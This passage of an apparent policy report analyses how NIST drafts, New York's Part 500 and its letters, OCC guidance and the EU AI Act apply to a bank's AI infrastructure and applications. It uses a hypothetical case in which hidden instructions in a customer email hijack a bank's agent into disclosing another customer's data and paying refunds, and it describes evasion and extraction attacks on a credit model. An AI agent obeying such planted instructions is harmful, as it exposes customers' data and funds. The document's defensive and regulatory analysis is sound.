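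Commenters also found the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" ambiguous. One proposed definition would have reminded organisations to extend their ordinary safeguards to AI components, their connections and their outputs. NIST preferred a definition under which the existing security programme is enough to keep risk at a level the organisation accepts. The reminder seems more useful, because a bank can have a sound programme for its payment servers and still overlook a cluster that its data scientists rented for a project.

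### How an overlay adapts a catalogue of controls

The profile recommends limiting an agent's permissions but leaves the bank to work out how. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, gives more detailed instructions. Each control has a code, a requirement and a discussion of how to apply it. Some requirements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, but it is voluntary for most private firms.

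Few organisations need every control, so NIST also publishes baselines, starting sets of controls for systems where a security failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. An overlay adapts the controls further for a particular technology or situation. It can add controls to a baseline, change a requirement, set a value that a control leaves open or expand a control's discussion section.

The first AI overlay is for predictive AI, which uses past data to estimate outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay. In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) assumes the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place. NIST matches known attacks on AI from its own taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, sets aside the controls the organisation should already have, and tailors the controls for each use.

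The outline works through eleven controls as examples, six of which are not in the moderate baseline. It adds discussion text to all eleven, fills in a blank in only one, and changes the requirements of none. So far, the overlay mostly explains how existing rules apply to a model, which fits NIST's view that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for any software. But the evidence is incomplete, because the outline names nearly fifty more controls without developing them, and NIST has asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that the catalogue lacks.

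### Working through the controls

Least privilege (AC-06) means giving each person or program only the access it needs. NIST applies it to training pipelines, the services that run models, and AI agents, and suggests separate accounts for each, with access to specific datasets, model files and machines. At the bank, the fine-tuning job could read past loan records and save new weights. The scoring service could read the weights and the current application but not the past records. NIST expects these permissions to change over a model's life, so the bank should withdraw the fine-tuning job's access when the job ends.

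A baseline configuration (CM-02) is a record of a system's approved setup. NIST includes the infrastructure, the AI software, the data pipelines and the model's settings in a single record, which is useful because faults can arise from the way these parts fit together. For example, an update to a data pipeline might start sending the credit model monthly income instead of annual income. The model would then refuse good borrowers, even though every server still matched its approved setup. A related control on analysing the effects of changes (CM-04) is meant to catch this before the update goes live, since even minor changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour.

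The overlay fills in the scanning frequency left blank in one control, vulnerability scanning (RA-05). The organisation should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on its own assessment of risk. A bank that scanned only once a year could leave a new weakness open for months after a change.

The control against exfiltration, or unauthorised removal of data (SC-07(10)), can apply both to an intruder who copies the credit model's weights and to the loan broker who probes the model with repeated applications. In its new text, NIST focuses on attackers who extract information through the application, and notes that ordinary IT methods may be enough to prevent exfiltration during development and training. The bank needs both defences, because a limit on outgoing traffic would not stop the broker. Real-time monitoring (SI-04(02))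 might stop the broker by raising alerts about activity that could indicate poisoning, evasion or attempted model extraction.

The advice on detecting unauthorised commands (SI-03(08)) is useful in fewer cases. NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as organisations identify SQL injection. This works for the credit model because an applicant's income should be a number, and the software can reject anything else. It would be unreliable for a language model, for the reasons David C gave.

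The difference matters for the second of the outline's two examples. The first uses sensor readings to predict when equipment will fail, and the second scans job applicants' CVs to predict which candidates will succeed. If a language model reads the CVs, a search for system commands will not find an instruction hidden in ordinary English. Even a model that cannot follow instructions might favour a CV stuffed with invisible keywords. The employer therefore has to test the whole screening process with manipulated CVs.

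### Use cases without a separate one for infrastructure

NIST plans overlays for five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI models and systems.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives credit underwriting as an example of predictive AI, so the bank's credit model belongs to the second use case. The bank's customer-service agent belongs to the third. Four of the five use cases are defined by how an organisation uses AI, and the last is for developers. None is specifically for companies that run data centres or rent out clusters. NIST describes the security of AI systems as closely intertwined with the security of the IT infrastructure they run on.

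This choice suits a firm that starts with a service and wants to know how to protect it. The bank can look up predictive AI and find advice on accounts, machines, data and the model in one place. Each example in the January outline also covers both on-premises and supplier-hosted models, so moving the credit model to a cloud would not require a different overlay. NIST still includes physical safeguards where it thinks a use of AI needs them. Its proposed additions for predictive AI include automatic voltage controls and alarms for environmental conditions.

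A company that rents out accelerators but neither develops nor uses AI models gets less help. It can follow the general catalogue, but it has to work out for itself what is different about accelerators, cluster-management software and very large stores of training data. Its customers' overlays do not replace this work, because customers cannot configure the layer that separates them from other tenants.

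Another difficulty is that two overlays would apply to the same equipment if the bank ran its credit model and an agent on one cluster. NIST says organisations can use overlays together, but the bank would still have to reconcile them. If the agent's overlay led the bank to keep detailed logs for a year and the credit model's overlay led it to keep them for six months, the bank could simply keep all the logs for a year. Network access would be harder to settle, because a connection that the agent needs to reach its tools could give an intruder a path to the loan records. Someone has to assess the whole cluster, but none of NIST's planned use cases is devoted to that.

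NIST's assumption that a firm already applies the moderate baseline also affects infrastructure more than applications. The baseline is a solid foundation, and repeating it in every overlay would waste space, but a private firm that has never used SP 800-53 could apply the AI overlay alone and miss ordinary protections. Even an experienced firm may still lack adequate protection, because "moderate" describes the harm a failure would do, while the RAND levels for model weights depend on who might attack. Copying a model might do only moderate harm to the company that uses it, but a foreign state might still want the model. NIST has invited alternatives to the assumption and plans to revisit it.

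### Applying the drafts to the two incidents

The profile adds little on how to keep out the intruder in Incident A, who came in through an exposed management page. It gives user authentication a Secure rating of 3 and offers no AI-specific advice on it. Megas and colleagues discuss protecting networks from unauthorised access by limiting where an AI agent can go, which would not have closed the page to an outsider. They leave closing the page to the firm's ordinary security programme.

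Their advice is more useful for recovery. The bank should keep protected, tested backups of approved model versions, clean training data and configuration files, and check the backups before using them. It should also record the training settings and dataset version behind each model. With these records, the bank could tell whether the intruder had altered the weights or training data as well as copying them. If the only clean copy were old, the bank would know which data to use for retraining.

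The predictive AI overlay is a closer fit, because the incident involved a fine-tuned credit model. If the bank had included the cluster software in the baseline configuration and scanned it at deployment, it should have found the open page. Separate accounts could have limited what the intruder copied, but only if the bank had also restricted the management software, which can start jobs under other accounts. The moderate baseline already includes access control and protection of network boundaries, so the bank's main failure was in controls that NIST assumes are in place rather than in the AI-specific additions.

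The profile covers Incident B, the attack through hidden text in an email, much more fully. The subcategories on identifying vulnerabilities, limiting permissions, protecting data in use and monitoring AI behaviour all apply, and each has a Secure rating of 1. Following the advice on permissions would have prevented the disclosure, and monitoring could have caught repeated refunds to one person, though possibly after the bank had paid some of them.

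For the response, Megas and colleagues advise reducing the model's access to data, tools or networks, using logs to find the cause and restoring a stable version. Restoration may not help here because, as they also note in the draft, earlier versions of a model may have the same weakness, and a more resistant replacement can be difficult to build. The bank would have to keep the agent's access narrow even after returning it to service. It should also contact the model's supplier and check whether privacy law requires it to notify the customer whose details it disclosed.

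No overlay is ready for this incident. NIST plans to release the volume on agents last, after those on predictive AI, generative AI and development. The bank could borrow the January outline's text on least privilege, which explicitly includes AI agents. It would have to choose its own controls from the general catalogue for the refund limit, human approvals and emergency suspension. The guidance available to the bank is therefore most detailed for the application that has no tools and least detailed for the one that can move money.

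### Status in late 2026

NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026, after the preliminary profile, and held three working sessions in April and May to prepare it. In mid-November, NIST's page for the project, now renamed the Cyber SI Profile, still didn't show it.

The overlays have also fallen behind schedule. NIST intended to release drafts of the general methodology and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. But in early December 2026, the newest document on NIST's project page was still the January outline. NIST had renamed the project on 20 October, from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS).

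NIST did not change the documents it had published, so the old and new names are both in use. A bank that wants a supplier to follow the profile should put the document number (NIST IR 8596) and the date of the draft in the contract. Otherwise the two companies could disagree about which version applies, especially if the next one has no priority ratings.

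## New York and federal banking supervision

NIST's drafts are voluntary for banks, but many financial firms in New York have had binding cybersecurity duties since 2017. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) set out these duties in 23 NYCRR Part 500. The regulation applies to anyone who needs a licence, charter or similar permission under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) lists New York-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, insurers, brokers and holders of the state's cryptocurrency licence among the firms the regulation covers.

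The rules that apply to the example bank depend on its charter. If it has a New York charter, it must follow Part 500, and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also supervises it. If it is a national bank, the OCC supervises it and Part 500 generally does not apply.

### What counts as an information system

Part 500 has no section on AI. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* reports that NYDFS declined to add one when it amended the regulation in 2023. The department instead told firms it expected them to cover AI risks in their risk assessments and cybersecurity programmes.

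The regulation can cover AI without a separate section because it defines "information system" broadly. In NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), the term means a set of electronic resources organised to collect, process, use, share or dispose of electronic information. The bank's rented cluster and its customer-service agent both fit this definition. The definition also includes specialised equipment such as "environmental control systems", so if the bank ran its own data centre, its cooling software would be an information system, whether an engineer called it infrastructure or an application.

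A firm must protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of these systems and of the nonpublic information stored on them. Nonpublic information includes a person's name combined with a Social Security or account number, so the bank's loan records qualify. It also includes business information whose disclosure or alteration would materially harm the firm, which probably covers the credit model's weights.

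The firm also needs written policies on a long list of subjects, including application security and physical security, which appear next to each other. The same senior officer or board approves the policies on both.

### The duties in practice

Five of Part 500's duties apply to the cluster and the agent as follows.

| Section and duty | Cluster | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 500.9: assess risks at least yearly, and after a change that materially alters cyber risk | Reassess when loan records move to rented machines | Reassess when the agent gains the power to pay refunds |
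| 500.7: limit access to what each user's job requires | Restrict who can start jobs and read the records | Restrict which files the agent can open |
| 500.5: test and scan for vulnerabilities, and repair them in good time | Scan for open management pages | Try to hijack the agent with hidden instructions |
| 500.8: use secure development practices, and test software from outside | Test software that the bank installs to manage the machines | Test the bank's own code and the supplier's model |
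| 500.11: assess suppliers and set minimum security practices for them | Cloud provider | Model supplier |

The firm must have a qualified tester try to break into its systems at least once a year, from both inside and outside. It must also run automated scans as often as its risk assessment indicates and promptly after any material change. It must review everyone's access privileges each year, and either disable or securely configure anything that allows remote control of a device.

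Part 500's wording suits servers better than AI agents in a few places. The access rule limits what a "user" can access, and Part 500 defines an authorised user as a person, meaning an individual or organisation. The definition mentions an "agent", but in the older sense of someone who acts for the firm. A bank could therefore argue that its AI agent is not a user and is exempt from the limit. That argument would probably fail, because the bank's general duty to protect nonpublic information is not restricted to users, and the employees who set up the agent are users themselves. The gap is smaller for an agent with administrator rights over the cluster, because the strict rules for privileged accounts expressly include service accounts, which programs use to log in.

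Section 500.5 requires a firm to "timely remediate" vulnerabilities, giving priority to those that pose the most risk. A firm can fix an open management page, but it has no complete fix for prompt injection. A sensible reading is that the firm must reduce that risk by other means, such as narrower permissions, but NYDFS has not stated this explicitly in the regulation.

The supplier rule covers companies that provide services to a firm and have access to the firm's nonpublic information. The company that supplies the agent's model qualifies, because it processes customers' emails and records. The cloud provider behind that company is harder to classify, since it may have no dealings with the bank. If the bank downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, the developer would receive none of the bank's information and would not count as a service provider. The bank would still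 have to test the model as outside software under section 500.8.

Part 500 exempts firms with fewer than 20 employees and contractors, counting those of their affiliates, from several sections, including those on vulnerability management and application security. These firms must still assess their risks, limit access, supervise suppliers and report incidents. A small insurance broker could therefore deploy an AI agent without any specific duty under Part 500 to test it for weaknesses, although the broker's risk assessment ought to cover the agent.

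### Three letters about AI

NYDFS has sent the industry three letters explaining how it applies Part 500 to AI, one on 16 October 2024 and two on 21 May 2026. The October letter covers attackers who use AI and firms' own AI, while the May letters are mostly about attackers.

Skeath, McMurrough and Lauber (2025), in *New York*, describe four risks that NYDFS identified in October 2024. Two come from attackers, who can use AI to impersonate people convincingly and to find and exploit weaknesses faster. The other two come from a firm's own use of AI. An AI system may need large stores of nonpublic information, which attract thieves, and it may make the firm dependent on more suppliers, any of which could give an attacker a way in.

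In May 2026, NYDFS wrote to firms' chief information security officers about "frontier" models that greatly speed up the search for software flaws. In *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*, Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026) think Anthropic's announcement of Mythos probably prompted the letter. A companion letter lists measures for any period of unusually high threat, including one caused by war or other geopolitical events.

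| Letter | Securing the firm's own AI | Resisting attackers who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, AI risks | Watch for unusual queries that may be extracting data; stop staff from entering nonpublic information into public AI tools; delete data the AI no longer needs; ask suppliers for assurances about their use of AI | Replace checks by text message, voice or video with security keys or digital certificates; train staff to verify urgent payment requests |
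| May 2026, frontier models | Test AI-written code, with human oversight, before using it | Repair flaws sooner; map dependencies on suppliers; check that logs and alerts are good enough |
| May 2026, heightened threats | Nothing specific to AI, though advice on secure coding and checking inputs applies | Twenty general measures, such as dividing networks, checking cloud settings and testing backups |

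A bank that followed only the May letters would be better protected against Incident A, in which an intruder got in through an open management page. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* lists disabling inactive ports, checking cloud configurations and reviewing privileged access among the recommended measures. NYDFS recommended these measures because of what attackers can do with AI, but all of them would also help secure a cluster that runs AI.

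The letters are less helpful against Incident B, in which hidden text in an email hijacked the agent. Prompt injection is not among the four risks in the October letter, although NYDFS did not present the list as complete. The closest advice is to monitor for queries that might extract nonpublic information. This monitoring could catch an outsider who asks the agent about many accounts but might miss one email that asks about a single account. Checking inputs would not reliably catch the hidden instruction either.

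The May NYDFS letter on frontier models helps with a gap in the supplier rule by advising firms to map their dependencies and to coordinate with important "downstream" providers as well as direct ones. The map for the bank's agent would include the cloud provider behind the model supplier. The bank would probably need the supplier's cooperation to draw this map, so the contract should require it.

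### Why letters that create no duties still matter

NYDFS states in all three letters that it is not adding requirements. The letters matter in practice because of existing duties, chiefly the risk assessment. Section 500.9 requires a firm to update its assessment when technology materially changes its risk, and the firm's cybersecurity programme has to follow from that assessment. NYDFS has told every security officer in the state that frontier models may change the risk, so a firm can hardly say it had no reason to consider them. It may still decide against a particular measure, but it should be able to show an examiner why.

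NYDFS can also use the letters in enforcement. According to Sidley, it has cited earlier industry letters in consent orders, which are settlements that require a firm to pay a penalty or change its practices. Greenberg Traurig describes a well-established pattern of the department using its non-binding guidance as the benchmark for examinations and enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask whether a firm has shortened its timetable for fixing flaws and how it checks AI-written code.

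These accounts agree, but they are limited evidence because all come from law firms that sell compliance advice, and Sidley does not name the orders. Even where a settlement cites the letter, the company might still have been penalized without it, because the underlying violation has to be of Part 500 itself.

NYDFS acknowledges that some of the measures for heightened threats in its letters go beyond the minimum in Part 500 but, as Greenberg Traurig points out, does not identify which ones. A firm therefore has to compare each measure with the regulation to find out whether it is optional. Small firms that are exempt from parts of the regulation should still consider the measures, since the exemptions do not apply to the letters.

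By 15 April each year, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign either a certification that the firm materially complied with Part 500 in the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years. If the executives certify compliance when the risk assessment omits a new AI agent, an examiner can discover the omission.

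NYDFS can treat a single failure as a violation. When it sets a penalty, it considers the harm to consumers, the firm's good faith and cooperation, and whether the firm's policies are consistent with recognised frameworks such as NIST's. This gives a New York firm a reason to follow NIST's voluntary guidance even when no contract requires it.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

Unlike Part 500, which is binding but general, the OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 is non-binding and contains detailed questions about AI. The OCC wrote it for examiners who assess national banks' use of AI in lending, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other ordinary business. According to a footnote, the OCC prepared the document with the help of SI, the federal term for AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

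The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Has the bank written down what the agent may not do? |
| Risk | Risk classification | How much harm could a wrong refund or reply cause? |
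| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops the agent from opening the wrong file? |
| Oversight | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Which manager is accountable for the agent? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can staff take over if the bank suspends it? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit | What evidence is there that the controls still work? |

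The cybersecurity component covers both infrastructure and applications. Morrison Foerster explains that controls may extend to an AI system's entire life cycle and its supporting infrastructure, and that they include access management, protection of data and model integrity, secure development, and recovery. An examiner reviewing an AI agent therefore has reason to ask about the machines that run it.

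The same component allows examiners to treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could get into a system or cause harm. Security specialists have traditionally counted things like open network ports and login pages, so they would count the bank's agent as adding one mailbox. If permissions are counted too, the agent also adds access to every customer's file and the power to pay out money, because anyone who hijacks it can use both. Narrowing the agent's permissions then reduces the attack surface even though the model stays the same.

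Examiners may expect more human oversight when the possible harm is greater. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who watches and can step in. A $40 refund that the bank can reverse may need only a human on the loop. That level of oversight is harder to justify for a reply that discloses a customer's data, because the disclosure cannot be undone. Reversibility is one of the factors for classifying risk, along with the sensitivity of the data, the scope of the agent's permissions and its autonomy.

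The component on operational resilience also covers agents that the bank does not run. Customers may soon use their own AI agents to write to the bank, so the bank's agent would be answering another machine. A customer's agent could send far more messages than a person, and it might pass on hidden instructions it had picked up elsewhere without the customer's knowledge.

### Why AI is not a separate risk category

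The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI introduces, amplifies or changes risks that banks already manage. A credit model that approves too many bad borrowers creates credit risk, one that unlawfully rejects good borrowers creates compliance risk, and a computing cluster that fails creates operational risk. Banks already have staff, limits and reports for each of these risks. With a separate AI category, banks could count the same loss twice or have two departments arguing over who should deal with it.

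For the same reason, a bank does not have to set a separate AI "risk appetite", a statement of how much risk its board will accept. The board may still set one, according to Morrison Foerster. The OCC also does not require banks to add up their AI risks into one total.

This approach can make it hard to see when several risks have a common cause. Suppose the bank uses one supplier's model to answer customers, summarise loan files and sort fraud alerts. Three departments might each record a modest risk, and none would report that a flaw in the model could disrupt all three services on the same day. The framework partly addresses this by saying that internal reports may cover concentrations and that examiners may use the framework to trace how an AI problem passes from one kind of risk to another. Both measures are optional, so a bank with poor communication between departments could miss the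 problem and still meet the OCC's expectations.

The OCC says that the framework creates no new requirements, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to use it even to assess themselves. Examiners are to concentrate on the most important uses of AI and adapt their work to the bank's size and complexity. A community bank with one drafting assistant should therefore not face the same examination as a global bank with hundreds of agents. The OCC also plans to update the framework regularly, so a bank that built its whole programme around the November text might have to revise that programme often.

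### Model-risk guidance and its gap

Federal banking supervisors distinguish between kinds of AI model, not between AI infrastructure and AI applications. On 17 April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk, which is the danger of loss from a model that is wrong or misused (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). The new guidance, OCC Bulletin 2026-13, excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

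The bulletin applies to the bank's credit model because the model is neither generative nor agentic. It does not cover the customer-service agent. The OCC's main document for examining that agent is the November framework, which the OCC describes as more applicable to generative and agentic SI. In the months between the two documents, examiners had no specific guidance from either for the kind of AI that can be hijacked by email.

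The line will be hard to apply to mixed systems. If the bank used a language model to turn applicants' letters into figures for the credit model, the bulletin would cover only the credit model. The effect of an error or a hidden instruction in the reading stage would reach the credit model as an ordinary number. Morrison Foerster notes that some model-risk principles may still be instructive for SI, so an examiner could ask the bank to validate both stages as one process.

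According to Orrick (2026), the federal banking agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic models, and the responses may lead to more guidance and shape what supervisors expect.

### Incident A under both regimes

If the bank has a New York charter, the open management page probably violated Part 500 before the intruder arrived. The bank had to configure remote control securely and scan its systems after a material change, which the new cluster surely was. It also had to require a second proof of identity at every login, unless its chief information security officer had approved an equally secure alternative in writing. A material failure to comply for any 24-hour period counts as a violation, so NYDFS would not have to prove that the failure caused the theft.

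The rules on recovery also matter because the bank could not score loan applications for nine hours. A firm must have business continuity plans, keep protected backups and test at least once a year that it can restore critical systems from them. A bank that had tested only its payment systems might be unprepared to restore the credit model.

An examiner at a national bank would treat the November framework as a secondary source because the stolen model is predictive. The open page is an ordinary security failure, and the OCC could address it under the federal information security standards of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which are binding and require a bank to run a programme that protects customer information. The model-risk bulletin becomes relevant when the bank wants to use the credit model again, because someone has to confirm that the intruder did not alter it.

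### Incident B under both regimes

Part 500 covers Incident B even though nobody broke into a server. The regulation defines a cybersecurity event as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to, disrupt or "misuse" an information system or the information stored on it. The customer in Incident B misused the agent by hiding instructions in an email.

Whether the bank violated Part 500 is harder to determine than in Incident A, because unauthorised access counts as a violation only if it resulted from non-compliance. NYDFS would have a good case if the bank had never added the agent to its risk assessment or tested it with hostile emails. The agent's access to every customer's file would also be hard to defend. But if the bank had tested the agent, limited it to the sender's file and capped total refunds, a new attack that tricked it into one improper refund might involve no violation.

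An OCC examiner would find the November framework much more useful here. The examiner could compare what the agent did with the bank's written statement of the agent's purpose and check how quickly staff could suspend it. Any penalty would again have to be based on rules such as the information security standards.

### Who has to be told, and when

Part 500 requires a firm to notify NYDFS within 72 hours of determining that a "cybersecurity incident" has occurred at the firm, an affiliate or a service provider. An attack counts as an incident if it affects the firm and requires the firm to notify another authority, if it is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the firm's normal operations, or if it puts ransomware into a material part of the firm's systems. The firm must then update NYDFS as it learns more.

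Since 2022, federal rules have required a bank to notify its federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that an incident has materially disrupted its services or a major line of business, or is reasonably likely to. Under federal guidance from 2005, a bank should also tell its supervisor as soon as possible about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information. New York's breach law, which applies to businesses of all kinds, requires them to notify affected residents and state authorities, including the attorney general.

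| Recipient | Deadline | Incident A | Incident B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYDFS, if the bank has a New York charter | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Yes | Probably only if the disclosure requires notice to another authority |
| Federal supervisor, for disruption | 36 hours after determining that an incident qualifies | If the halt in lending was material | Probably not |
| Federal supervisor, for sensitive customer data | As soon as possible | Yes | If the reply included, for example, a name and account number |
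| Affected New Yorkers and state authorities | 30 days after discovery, for residents | Yes, if the records include Social Security numbers | If the reply included similar private information |

In Incident A, the theft of customer records makes the event an incident under Part 500, because the breach law requires the bank to notify the attorney general. This is true however the bank assesses the nine-hour stoppage. Whether the federal 36-hour rule applies depends on the stoppage. A bank that lends mainly online would probably have to report it, while one whose staff could assess applications by hand might not.

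Whether the bank must report Incident B to NYDFS depends on what the agent disclosed in one email. If it disclosed another customer's Social Security number, the bank must notify the authorities under the breach law, and therefore must also notify NYDFS within 72 hours. If it disclosed only a name and a few card purchases, the bank may not have to notify NYDFS, even though the same weakness could have exposed every customer. Supervisors who rely on incident reports could therefore learn little about prompt injection until an attack causes serious losses.

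The deadlines for notifying supervisors also start only when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred. A stopped cluster is obvious within minutes, but a wrong disclosure by the agent may go unnoticed until the other customer complains, perhaps weeks later. Better monitoring of the agent would limit the damage and let the bank notify supervisors sooner.

A thief who copied the credit model might also demand money to keep it private. If the bank had a New York charter and paid, it would have to tell NYDFS within 24 hours and explain in writing within 30 days why the payment was necessary and what alternatives it had considered.

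### The RAISE Act and model weights

The company that supplies the agent's language model holds no New York financial licence, so Part 500 affects it only through its contract with the bank. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the governor signed in December 2025, gives NYDFS more direct power over the largest developers. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that amendments to the act allow the department to oversee these developers' risk governance and to make and enforce rules for it, even if Part 500 does not cover them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

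The amendments draw heavily on SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Under that approach, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses cybersecurity to stop anyone inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased model weights without permission. The approach does not require a particular level of protection, such as one of RAND's five, so a developer with a modest plan could comply unless NYDFS used its new rulemaking authority to require more.

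The bank's credit model is far too small to fall under the RAISE Act, so the bank remains responsible for the model's weights under Part 500. For the agent, NYDFS will supervise both parties to the contract: the bank for the permissions it grants, and a large developer for how it protects its weights. Neither role clearly includes making the developer's model more resistant to prompt injection. The RAISE Act addresses catastrophic harm, and a few improper refunds are far less serious, so the bank would still have to negotiate with the developer for a more resistant model.

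## European Union law for financial firms

New York covers the example bank's cluster and its customer-service agent in one regulation, but the European Union (EU) covers them through several laws. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) are mainly product-based and bind companies that make AI systems, models, hardware or software. DORA, the law on financial firms' technology, and NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important services, are entity-based. The bank's EU business is a financial firm, the maker of a credit model and a customer of cloud and AI suppliers, so it has to work out which law applies to each part of its AI.

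| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must secure | Main enforcer | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The AI system | National authorities; usually the financial supervisor for a bank | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission, through its AI Office | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
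| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including cloud and data-centre services | Networks, computer systems and their physical surroundings | National authorities | Yes, through national laws |
| CRA | Makers and sellers of hardware and software products | The product, including updates after sale | National authorities | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
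| DORA | Financial firms, and suppliers designated as critical | All technology the firm uses | Financial supervisors | Since 17 January 2025 |

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The original deadline for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III was 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices now has until 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original schedule, according to the law firm Cooley.

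### Article 15 and the credit model

The AI Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" if they could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness concerns errors and faults that arise without an attacker, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attempts by unauthorised third parties to change a system's use, output or performance.

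The article also lists five dangers specific to AI. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them.

| Danger in Article 15 | How it could affect the credit model |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A fraud ring repays small loans promptly, so the model learns to trust applicants like its members |
| Model poisoning | The bank fine-tunes an existing model that someone has already tampered with |
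| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An applicant changes details that have nothing to do with repayment until the score rises |
| Confidentiality attacks | A broker works out the model's rules from hundreds of applications |
| Model flaws | The model treats a missing income figure as a high income, and applicants find out |

Most of these attacks work through data and would leave every server in its approved state. Article 15 therefore mainly concerns the AI system's behaviour, though an intruder who broke into the cluster and altered the weights would also be exploiting a vulnerability to change the system's outputs.

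Article 15 of the AI Act sets no minimum level of security. It requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that paragraph does not mention cybersecurity. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but need not declare how often attacks succeed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and notes that little earlier research had examined them. Until standards are published, a bank and its supervisor could reasonably disagree about what level of security is "appropriate".

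The bank counts as the provider of its credit model even though it never sells it, because the Act covers a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service for its own use. If the bank bought a finished scoring service instead, the seller would be the provider and the bank would be a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system. It would then have to follow the seller's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

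A high-risk system lawfully in service before the December 2027 deadline can stay in service without meeting the new requirements until its provider significantly changes the design. Retraining the credit model on another year's loan records probably wouldn't change its design, but rebuilding it with a different method probably would. This spares banks from redoing work that met the law at the time, but it also gives them a reason to finish models before the deadline and then put off improvements, including ones that would make the models safer.

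### Why the agent is probably not high-risk

Bierecki (2026), in *The Relevance of the Proportionality Principle under DORA*, identifies two uses in Annex III that matter most to financial firms. One is assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons (individuals, not companies), with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The bank's credit model is therefore high-risk if it scores people, but a model that scored only companies would fall outside the credit category.

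Answering questions about fees and paying refunds of up to $500 are not on the list of high-risk uses. The agent would become high-risk if the bank let it decide which customers could have an overdraft, because that decision depends on their creditworthiness. For the agent's current tasks, the AI Act mainly requires the bank to be transparent. Since 2 August 2026, a company that provides an AI system for talking to the public has had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

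The Act's cybersecurity duty therefore covers the application that only lending staff can use but not the one that anyone can email, because legislators ranked systems by the harm a decision could do to a person. A wrongly refused loan can do more harm than a wrong answer about a card fee. The ranking does not account for access to data and money, which attackers look for.

Even if the agent were high-risk, it would be unclear whether Article 15 covered Incident B, in which a customer hid instructions in an email. The hidden text fits the article's description of an input designed to make a model err. But the bank invites customers to write to the agent, so its lawyers might deny that the sender was an "unauthorised third party". The better interpretation is that authorisation depends on what the sender had permission to do. He could ask about his own account but had no authority to direct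 the agent to someone else's.

### Article 55 joins the model to its building

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model".

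Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes how the provider can secure weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with technical measures, security policies, and digital and physical access controls. The provider should consider dangers including theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised release and the circumvention of safety measures. A single duty makes sense for weights, because a thief can get the same model by copying them through a badly secured server or by carrying out a disk.

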